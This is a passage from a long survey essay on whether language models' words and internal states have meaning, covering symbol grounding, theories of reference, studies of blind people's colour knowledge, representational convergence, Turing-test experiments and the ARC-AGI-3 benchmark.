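Harnad thought a system had to sense and act for its first words to have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor bodies are necessary, because feedback on text can provide the right kind of selection. They also think neither is sufficient. SayCan, a 2022 robot system, used a language model to break an instruction into simple actions the robot could carry out. The language model did not learn from whether those actions succeeded, so connecting it to a robot gave its states no new function.

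Their treatment of CLIP is less convincing. CLIP learned to match photographs with captions, and they doubt that its states refer because it was trained only to make the right matches. But the Othello model was trained only to predict the right text. If tracking the board helped that model predict moves, tracking dogs could have helped CLIP match pictures of dogs with captions about them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a body can help when a model learns from what it does. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they point to vision-language-action models such as Gemini Robotics, in which training keeps some states because they help the robot bring about a particular result. They add that a model's states might have contents unlike any human concept. If so, we could correctly judge that a state is about something but mistranslate it as "dog".

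### Would a tuned controller qualify?

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device for keeping something such as a room's temperature steady. The controller sets a heater's power by the rule

power = *a* × *e* + *b* × (total of past *e*) + *c* × (rate of change of *e*),

where *e* is the gap between the desired temperature and the measured one. An engineer adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* until the room stays at the right temperature. The controller's signal carries information about the room, and the engineer keeps the settings that make good use of it. If this is enough for reference, the controller has a state that refers to the room's temperature.

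One could reply that the engineer decided what the controller's signal would stand for, whereas nobody decided what a language model's vectors would stand for. Kryszak anticipates this objection and asks why the difference should matter, since people judge success in both cases. It may be better to accept that the controller has a state about temperature. That state can be wrong, for example if someone holds a candle near the sensor. Coelho Mollo and Millière could easily accept this, because they do not claim that having content is enough for understanding.

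But accepting it makes their conclusion less significant. If a heating controller has intrinsic meaning, then finding it in a chatbot is little evidence that the chatbot resembles a person. A stricter theory could exclude the controller by requiring a state to respond to the same thing through very different inputs. Some language models might still meet this requirement, since they can recognise the same fact in many different wordings.

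### Meaning from relations among words

In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its role in thinking, or how it relates to other concepts. A language model's internal states also relate to each other in this way, so Piantadosi and Hill think the model probably captures important aspects of meaning. They say we can find out whether it does only by studying how those states relate to each other, not from the model's design or training data.

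This works best for words such as "and". Someone who understands "and" can infer "it is cold and it is wet" from the two separate sentences, and can infer either sentence from the combined one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, by giving an output only when both its inputs are on, without meaning "and". They conclude that the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only when the parts it joins already have meaning. Adding more relations doesn't solve this problem, for the reason Newman gave.

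The objection is strong if the aim is to explain reference. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, "water" would have the same conceptual role in the Earth and Twin Earth models, and that role would not determine which liquid the word referred to in either model. But Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that conceptual roles explain all of meaning.

### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meanings only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models cannot have these intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a sports bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. They think unambiguous words also need intentions, since any string could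 mean different things in different possible languages. The intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words.

They give several reasons for thinking that a model cannot have even these simple intentions. A tokeniser splits text into pieces that often aren't words, and it gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so they think it cannot register that its numbers stand for language. And because a language model learns by predicting tokens, they argue that any beliefs it had would be only about tokens.

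The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network, before the model combines it with the vectors of the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on an earlier model, BERT, in which the vectors for different senses of a word formed separate clusters. The point about proteins would also count against brains, since, as Hayek noted, nerve impulses are much alike whichever sense organ they come from. Training on feedback about accuracy rewards more than predicting the next token in existing text.

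Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit beliefs creates a further difficulty for them. On their account, these beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them, and implicit intentions connect the units to behaviour. The Othello model seems to have internal units of this kind for the squares of a board, and they affect its moves. This suggests that we have to look inside a chatbot to find out whether it has similar units for Peano. We cannot rule them out just because the model trains on tokens.

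They call the apparent meaning of chatbots' answers ersatz meaning, and explain it as a useful pretence. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that bats can, you read "bat" as the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. But if you read the ants' trail the same way, you would have no reason to believe it. A good explanation of why we can learn from a model's answers has to include the fact that its training text came from people who knew about bats.

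### Meaning borrowed from people

Several philosophers say that a model's outputs have meaning, but that the meaning comes from people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider whether a model is like a photocopier. A photocopy of a book means what the book means, even though the photocopier intends nothing. They argue that even a new sentence produced by a model could get its meaning from the human text the model was trained on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps its meaning only because the copier preserves the original, but a model can produce text that nobody has written.

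Lederman and Mahowald find a harder case in new names. Suppose a woman describes three stray cats to a chatbot, and it calls the thin grey one Biscuit. When she later describes their behaviour, it says that Biscuit should see a vet. Nobody had used that name for that cat before, so its reference cannot come from the training text. The chatbot's first use of the name already seems to be about the grey cat, before the woman could have given it a reference by accepting it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that we could explain such cases if models had beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers would accept this explanation because they think that having beliefs and intentions just means behaving in ways that beliefs and intentions explain well. On this view, even very simple creatures could have them without being conscious.

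Luciano Floridi and colleagues think that models bypass the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, by working with text written by people who have already connected words to the world. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs similarly argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, which models can reproduce without having the mental capacities of the people who created those patterns. This explains why chatbots can write sensibly about experiences they have never had, and why they repeat clichés and biases.

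These accounts plausibly explain where a model's abilities come from, but they don't settle whether its states refer. People also get many of their concepts from others, and someone who has only read about uranium can still think about it. To show that a model merely borrows meaning, one would have to show that it lacks something a reader has. Durt, Froese and Fuchs think conscious experience is part of the difference, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière require only information and selection for reference.

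The positions give different verdicts on a model's outputs and internal states, and few of them claim that it understands anything:

| Position | Outputs | Internal states | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Words may refer because of their history | No claim | No claim |
| Koch | Names and many other words refer | Assumes no mental states like ours | Not needed for reference |
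| Ostertag | History alone does not make words refer | Doubts that there are intentions to refer | No claim |
| Baggio and Murphy | Words do not refer, though we can judge outputs true or false | Lack the cognitive systems needed for most meanings | No intention to communicate |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Some have intrinsic meaning | Some refer after feedback training, and perhaps in limited domains before it | No claim |
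| Piantadosi and Hill | Reflect conceptual roles | Capture part of meaning through their relations | Partial at most |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless, though readers treat them as meaningful | No beliefs or intentions about what words mean | None |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Mostly derived meaning, with new names as a hard case | Beliefs and intentions are possible on some theories | No claim |
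| Floridi and colleagues | Depend on human grounding | Not grounded by the model itself | None |
| Durt, Froese and Fuchs | Reflect patterns of human use | Model those patterns, not mental capacities | None |

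## How much of what the senses teach can be learned from text alone?

Harnad thinks a language model lacks something essential because it has never seen or touched anything. Experiments can show how much this affects what a system can learn. Psychologists have compared people born blind with sighted people, and computer scientists have compared text-trained models with people and with models trained on pictures. They have found that language carries a great deal of information about how things look. It is harder to say what a system has once it has extracted that information.

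### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He argued that such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but take "yellow" to name a texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults in the laboratory and 35 online. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and said whether each had fur, feathers, scales or bare skin. They also sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by one feature at a time. The blind participants knew a good deal about the animals' appearance. Fifteen of the 20 judged elephants bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted participants in the laboratory. But only sighted participants consistently judged bears bigger than cows, and half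 of the blind participants said hippos have fur.

If blind people learn such things by remembering descriptions, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. The researchers measured ease of description by the probability that two words, picked at random from the sighted participants' descriptions, would be the same:

*D* = Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1),

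where *N* is the total number of words and *n* is the number of times each different word occurs. If seven people call a pile of animals "white" and three call it "pale", *D* is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or about 0.53. The researchers then compared the two groups' piles. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs of animals in the same order of similarity.

| Feature | Ease of description (*D*) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
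|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Colour was the easiest feature to describe, yet blind and sighted participants disagreed about it most. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Blind participants were also more likely to say that sharks have scales, as most fish do, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference worked better than looking in this case.

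Perhaps sighted people can easily describe animals' colours but seldom bother to. Few people need to tell a friend that crows are black. Kim and colleagues mention this explanation but know of no evidence for it.

Bedny's group found a similar pattern with other objects. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested 20 blind and 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. They made the same distinctions about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. So a blind person may know that two bananas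 are probably the same colour without knowing what that colour is.

People can also know a fact about colour without relying on it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Even some odd associations with colour seem to spread partly through language. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

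Brain scans suggest that seeing adds a second record of the same facts. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang and colleagues found information about the colours of fruit and vegetables in part of the temporal lobe in both blind and sighted people, but in a colour-sensitive part of the visual cortex only in sighted people.

These results count against Locke, but they don't show that language alone would be enough. The blind participants could hear, touch and move, and many had presumably stroked a dog or held a banana. A model trained only on text has no such experience to learn from.

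### Putting the same questions to language models

In a later experiment from the same laboratory, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a language model, GPT-4, how many colours various manufactured objects probably have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025). The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but not the other. For example, it would help a fairy tale book but not an instruction manual, and fruit sweets but not painkillers.

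Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. On average, a sighted participant's answers correlated at 0.72 with the combined answers of a separate sighted group. The figure for blind participants was 0.59, and GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of either group. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours get a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about manuals included the words "Most I've seen usually have a base color", which presumably came from text by people who had seen manuals.

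Hauptman and colleagues also looked at how many more colours each group gave to one member of a pair than to the other. On this measure, GPT-4's answers agreed with those of blind participants (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted ones (0.23). GPT-4 may resemble blind people more than sighted people here, but with only 30 pairs, the gap between these figures could partly be chance. What is easy for a model also differs from what is easy for a blind person. GPT-4 can correctly give pink as the colour of axolotls, a fact that can't be worked out from what an axolotl is, whereas half of the blind participants in the earlier study didn't name yellow for bananas. A model can learn a huge number of such facts because it is trained on far more text than anyone could read.

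The largest comparison, published by Qihui Xu and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, used existing human ratings of about 4,400 words. In one set, 829 people had rated words on scales such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through each sense, and through actions with body parts such as the hands or feet. The researchers asked models from OpenAI and Google the same questions and compared their answers with people's. The models agreed with people most on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones and least on those about movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, were closer to people on scales related to vision than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

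This fits the idea that other kinds of training can fill gaps left by text. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its exposure to images, so the comparison can't show that the images made the difference. The questions are also odd to ask a machine. A model asked how much it experiences dancing with its feet might answer badly because it lacks information about dancing or because it has no feet.

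Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) got a different result when they asked models to judge how similar pairs of sounds, tastes and colours are. The models' judgements matched people's fairly well in all six areas tested, and training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage with colours. However, the researchers presented the colours as computer codes that list the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could get part of the answer from the numbers.

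It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained only on text, while Xu's team counted GPT-4 among the models that had learned from images. OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model that accepts pictures and has published little about its training, so a version that takes in only text may still have learned from images. Most leading models now train on images too, so the clearest evidence about text alone comes from older models whose training data researchers know more about.

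### Colour wheels and maps

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the vectors for colour words from several such models, including BERT. They compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between the colours in a standard colour space designed to reflect how colours look to people. The two sets of distances corresponded better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

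A correspondence like this leaves open which direction in the model's space is which, as in the square of colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) found that a few examples can help to settle this. They gave GPT-3 examples of positions in a simple grid, labelled with some of the words for directions, then asked it about directions it had seen no examples of. The largest models often answered correctly. They still could when the researchers rotated the whole grid, so that "left" consistently pointed somewhere new, but not when the researchers assigned the words at random. GPT-3 had therefore learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and used the examples to work out how those relations fitted the grid.

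Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for geography inside Llama 2, a family of text-trained models. They fed a model the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded its internal vectors. Then they tried to calculate each place's latitude and longitude from its vector *v* with a formula such as

latitude = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *b*.

They chose the weights using some of the places and tested the formula on others. For places around the world, the formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in position, but it did much worse within New York City. Similar formulas worked for dates, such as when historical figures died.

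Strikingly, a system that has only read about Lisbon and Nairobi encodes roughly where they are. But researchers set the weights in the formula that extracts these locations, using coordinates they already had. Like the probe of the Othello model, the formula does not by itself show that the model uses the information.

Much simpler methods also recover maps. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from how often newspapers mentioned them together. This works because journalists tend to mention nearby cities in the same article. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later applied the method to *The Lord of the Rings* and recovered a rough map of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is fictional, so that map can only reflect what Tolkien wrote. A map recovered from newspapers also reflects real geography, because journalists write about places that exist, but someone who saw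 only the two sets of vectors could not tell which one described a real place.

### Do pictures and words lead to the same structure?

If text and pictures both reflect the same world, models trained on each might come to organise things in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that they do, and that the similarity grows as the models improve. They gave about a thousand pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten most similar items according to each model and measured what share appeared on both lists. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. The highest scores were about 0.16, far above the 0.01 expected by chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether this was strong agreement obscured by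 noise or weak agreement.

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. It relies on a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

Suppose that 10 per cent of scenes contain a dog, 4 per cent contain a lead and 3 per cent contain both. Chance alone would put both in 0.4 per cent of scenes, so they occur together 7.5 times as often as chance predicts, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2. If every event left exactly one distinct trace in pictures and one in text, this number would be the same for pictures as for text. Models that learned to reproduce such numbers from either source would then end up with the same structure.

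In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) object that much writing doesn't record events. The words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have similar neighbours in their respective models, and so do pictures of dragons, although dragons don't exist. Text also doesn't preserve how often things occur, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. According to Hauptman and colleagues, some smaller language models associate bananas with green because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual.

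Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure, but reject the conclusion that this structure reveals reality at its most fundamental level. They think it reflects patterns in how people experience the world. They support the more modest claim with a wide range of studies, including one in which Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one text model into those of another. Jha's team had no matched examples and no access to the original texts or to the first model. They trained a network to convert vectors into a shared form and back, and the translated vectors had a similarity of up to about 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The team also recovered some of the original texts' content from the translated vectors. The study mainly shows that models trained on human writing resemble each other.

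Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Schnaus and colleagues tried to match ten categories of picture to ten words using only the similarities within each set. In the best cases, their method found the right matching out of 3,628,800 possibilities. A similar approach classified individual pictures correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. As with the colours and the villages, though, the researchers knew beforehand that both sets were about the same ten things.

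### How easy is it to find similarity?

Some ways of comparing models can show similarity where there is none. Researchers often look for a linear map, a rule that stretches and rotates one model's space to fit the other's. Suppose a vision model describes each picture with 1,000 numbers, and a researcher has 500 pictures paired with words. Unless some of the picture vectors are combinations of others, there is a linear map that sends every picture exactly to its word. Such a map would exist even if the words were shuffled. Researchers therefore have to test the map on pairs they didn't use to fit it. In one study of brain recordings that Ramidi and Scharp describe, the researchers fitted a map using 90 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest.

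Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that several popular measures also give higher scores to larger networks, whether or not the networks have more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Vision and language models still tended to place the same items close together, which is the best-supported part of Huh's claim.

A similarity can also be real but very small. Ramidi and Scharp cite an experiment that compared vectors from the language model ELMo with the brain activity of people listening to stories. The correlation was 0.086, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in rank. Brain recordings are noisy, so the true relationship may be stronger, but this is weak evidence for a shared structure of meaning. Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that common methods of producing vectors may make different kinds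 of data look more alike than they are.

Even so, the shared structure seems useful. Ramidi and Scharp return to Bender and Koller's octopus and give it a camera. By comparing the similarities among its pictures with those among the islanders' words, the octopus might work out which pictures go with which words. It could then use what the islanders say to produce a picture of a coconut, though it has never seen one. In a simulation they describe, a learner that already knew 21 links between words and pictures could match two new words to two new pictures about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. With 83 links, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. This supports Harnad's idea that a small stock of grounded words can help a learner a great deal, but the learner still needs pictures as well as text.

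### Learning words from one child's camera

In a project at New York University, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on what a child saw and heard. Sam, a boy in Australia, wore a small camera on his head for a few hours a week from the age of six months to about two years. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1 per cent of his waking life, which contained some 600,000 frames and 37,500 things that people said to him. The network learned to give similar vectors to a frame and to words spoken at about the same time, and different vectors to frames and words from different moments.

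They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures from Sam's videos, and checked which picture it matched most closely to the word. It was right 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored only a little higher, at 67 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the words and frames before training, the network did hardly better than chance. Its score fell to 35 per cent on pictures of single objects against a white background, which looked quite unlike Sam's house.

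The result shows that a network can learn some words from ordinary experience, without inborn knowledge of language, by linking them to what was in view when they were spoken. But people had already transcribed the speech into separate words, which no one did for Sam. The network also lacked most of what Sam could learn from, such as reaching for the ball or looking where his mother was looking. The test covered 22 categories, mostly things a camera can film, and it is harder to see how the same method would teach "yesterday" or "pretend".

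Vong and Brenden Lake (2025) tested whether the result depended on something particular to Sam. They automatically transcribed over 500 hours of video from three children and separately trained networks of several designs on each child's recordings. These networks also learned to connect words with pictures and could apply the words to new examples, though what they learned varied from child to child.

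These networks learn far fewer words from far less data than a language model does, but each word is linked directly to things someone filmed. Whether this makes the words meaningful to the network depends on which theory of grounding is right. Harnad would say that the network hasn't learned what to do with a ball. Coelho Mollo and Millière would care whether training selected the network's states for tracking balls or only for making correct matches, the doubt they raised about CLIP.

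### Could anything think without senses?

David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a lack of senses would not by itself prevent a system from thinking. He asks us to consider a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never had any senses. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man whom God creates floating in empty space with his limbs apart so that he can't feel his own body. Avicenna held that this man would still know that he existed.

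A pure thinker might reason about numbers and logic, or reflect on its own thoughts. It doesn't seem to need eyes to understand that there is no largest prime, though it might be unable to think about what red looks like. If some thought is possible without senses, then never having sensed anything doesn't by itself prove that a language model doesn't think. Chalmers doesn't conclude that language models do think, since they might lack something else that thought requires.

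One objection is that we can imagine a pure thinker only by taking a mind like our own and subtracting the senses, and a human being who had never sensed anything might never develop thoughts. This is a fair point about people, whose brains need stimulation to develop normally, but it doesn't show that every possible thinker must develop the same way.

The argument also helps less with the thoughts that matter most in the dispute over reference. Numbers are a special case because thinking about them may not require any contact with them. To think about Lisbon, a system presumably needs some connection to it, which a language model may have through its training text. We could even call reading a very narrow sense. The model would then be more like the man in sensory deprivation who has only a text screen than like Avicenna's floating man.

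### Symbols that predict one another

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), Barenholtz infers, more radically, from the success of text-trained models that language works by generating more language, as well as images and action, rather than by describing the world, and that this is the best explanation of how it works in people too. He imagines archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in an unknown script and find that they can predict the right side of each tablet from the left side alone. He argues that language models show our own language is predictable in the same way. A model learns how "red" relates to "orange", "blood" and "firetruck" but nothing about how red looks, yet it can produce fluent language.

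Models show that relations among words are enough to continue a text well, but the explanation for many of those relations lies outside language. "Red" occurs near "blood" largely because blood is red. If a disease turned everybody's blood green, people would soon write different sentences, and models trained on them would learn different relations. Phillip Hart, a reader of Barenholtz's essay, makes the related point that children first learn words by noticing what their parents use them for, and only later master the patterns in which the words occur.

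The experiments with blind people raise a further difficulty for Barenholtz. Blind and sighted people sorted animals by colour very differently, but if human language ran entirely on relations among words, seeing animals should make little difference to what a person says about them. Barenholtz could reply that a sighted person's language is connected to a separate system for images, which generates continuations of its own. That would account for the difference, but the image system gets its material from things people have seen, so what they say would still depend partly on seeing the world.

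Suppose the tablets turn out to be tables of tides. The algorithm that predicts them would probably have some internal quantity that rises and falls with the phases of the moon, and an astronomer could find it. She would then know that the tablets contain information about the moon and that the algorithm had extracted it, but not whether the quantity meant anything to the algorithm. Because of Newman's objection, she could say the quantity was about the moon only by adding that the moon caused the tides the scribes recorded. That causal link may be enough for reference, as Ramidi and Scharp suggest when they ground a model's words in patterns "that are caused in the right way". But the algorithm would use the quantity only to fill in the right-hand side of a tablet, which it would still do correctly if the sea no longer existed.

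## What would count as evidence that a machine understands?

We usually judge whether a friend understands a joke by whether she laughs at the right moment or can explain it. A chatbot can explain jokes too, but it might do so by reproducing explanations that people have written. How much a result should change our minds depends on how likely it would be if the system did not understand. In probability theory the rule is

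odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | it understands) / P(result | it does not).

Good answers are weak evidence that a machine understands when its training text contains people's answers to the same questions. Suppose a chatbot explains a famous joke. A system that understood the joke might succeed 90 per cent of the time, and one that had only stored people's explanations might succeed 85 per cent of the time. Success would then multiply the odds that the chatbot understands the joke by 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. If a comedian wrote the joke this morning, the system with only stored explanations might succeed just 10 per cent of the time, and the same success would multiply the odds by 9. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

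### Passing for a person

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of behaviour in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. According to *Who are you?* (2026), Turing took his standard from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether judges would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that with machines around the year 2000, judges would have a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes, and people sometimes mistake this prediction for the pass mark.

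Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments that they first circulated in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 five-minute games. Some models had a "persona" prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others had only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges were paying attention. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes with other online workers. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge took the machine for the human, where guessing would give 50:

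| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was prompted to adopt a persona, and 36 per cent of the time without the persona. The prompt changed how GPT-4.5 wrote, but it can hardly have doubled what GPT-4.5 understood, so the test must be measuring something other than understanding.

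The judges' methods support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Jones and Bergen add that style cannot explain everything, because a machine has to seem more human than the person it is up against. That is fair, but a system that understood everything could still fail by knowing too much, so neither passing nor failing is strong evidence about understanding.

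### Games with no instructions

Researchers can keep a machine from relying on stored answers by setting problems whose answers nobody has published. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports the best scores only on tasks it has not made public. Its latest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing.

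When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent under one set of conditions and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The conditions differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the code that controls how a model runs. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but it may underestimate what they can do. OpenAI's *How enabling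 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first of six levels on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning. A person who forgot her train of thought after every move would also play badly, and we would not conclude that she couldn't understand the game.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions used by those who completed it. With the second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would still learn from fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

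A model can still get a high score without much general ability. In an earlier test, a version of Claude scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game using a harness that people had built for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness is a less likely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's score, because neither of the harnesses it used contained a strategy for the games. Companies may also train their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests this plausibly explains another model's improvement in July, though Anthropic had not explained the improvement.

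Even so, the result is good evidence against the claim that models can only retrieve what people have written. If understanding a game means working out its rules and using them to plan, GPT-6 Astra seems to understand these games. ARC Prize does not claim that the model has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The games also don't require the player to know what any words mean, so they don't help settle whether a model understands "water" or "fire".

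In a comment on the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak proposes a test that would connect a game with ordinary meaning. A model receives only the list of moves in a chess-like game on a very large board and is asked whether the two players are more likely than other pairs to marry. The moves leave the white pieces in the shape of a heart. To answer correctly, the model would have to work out the shape from the moves and know what people mean by it. Kryszak suspects somebody has already put the idea online, which would make a right answer less impressive.

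### Harnad's robot

Harnad thinks conversation is the wrong thing to test. He calls Turing's game T2 and insists that the machine be able to keep it up for a lifetime, like a pen pal, because a few minutes of chat are too easy to fake. His own standard, T3, requires a robot that nobody could tell from a person by anything it says or does in the world over a lifetime. T4 would also require it to be like us inside, which he thinks is more than we need, since we don't inspect our friends' brains before deciding that they understand us.

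T3 is stronger than T2 because the robot's words have to fit its actions. If it says the pan is still greasy, it should go on scrubbing. Nobody has built a robot that passes, but a machine that falls far short could still provide evidence. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested RT-2, an early vision-language-action model that had learned from web text and pictures as well as records of a robot's movements. When someone asked it to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur from several objects, although its movement records contained no such instruction. On tasks unlike those in the records, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model that had not been trained on web data.

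This resembles Harnad's example of learning what a zebra is from "horse" and "stripes", since RT-2 combined a description with its ability to recognise and handle things. A stricter experiment would use only text to teach a robot a new word for a fruit that appeared in none of its training pictures, then ask it to fetch one from a mixed bowl. If it could do this with many new words, it would be hard to argue that its words were connected only to other words.

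T3 may also be too strict. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that knowledge of the world doesn't require direct contact with it, because people constantly use what others already know as evidence for something new. A paralysed astronomer would fail T3 and still understand astronomy. Harnad can reply that the astronomer learned her first words by seeing and touching things. But that reply makes understanding depend on how she learned, which T3 does not test.

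### Right definition, wrong example

Failures seem easier to interpret. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described one kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to fill a gap in a poem that followed it, the model supplied a word that did not rhyme. It then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time about whether something was an example of it, compared with half the time for guessing (an error score of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). They also often failed when asked to produce or edit examples.

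Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an examiner can ask a student for a definition without testing every use of the concept, because people who can define a concept usually understand it in other ways too. They conclude that if a model makes mistakes that no person would make, its correct definition doesn't support the same inference.

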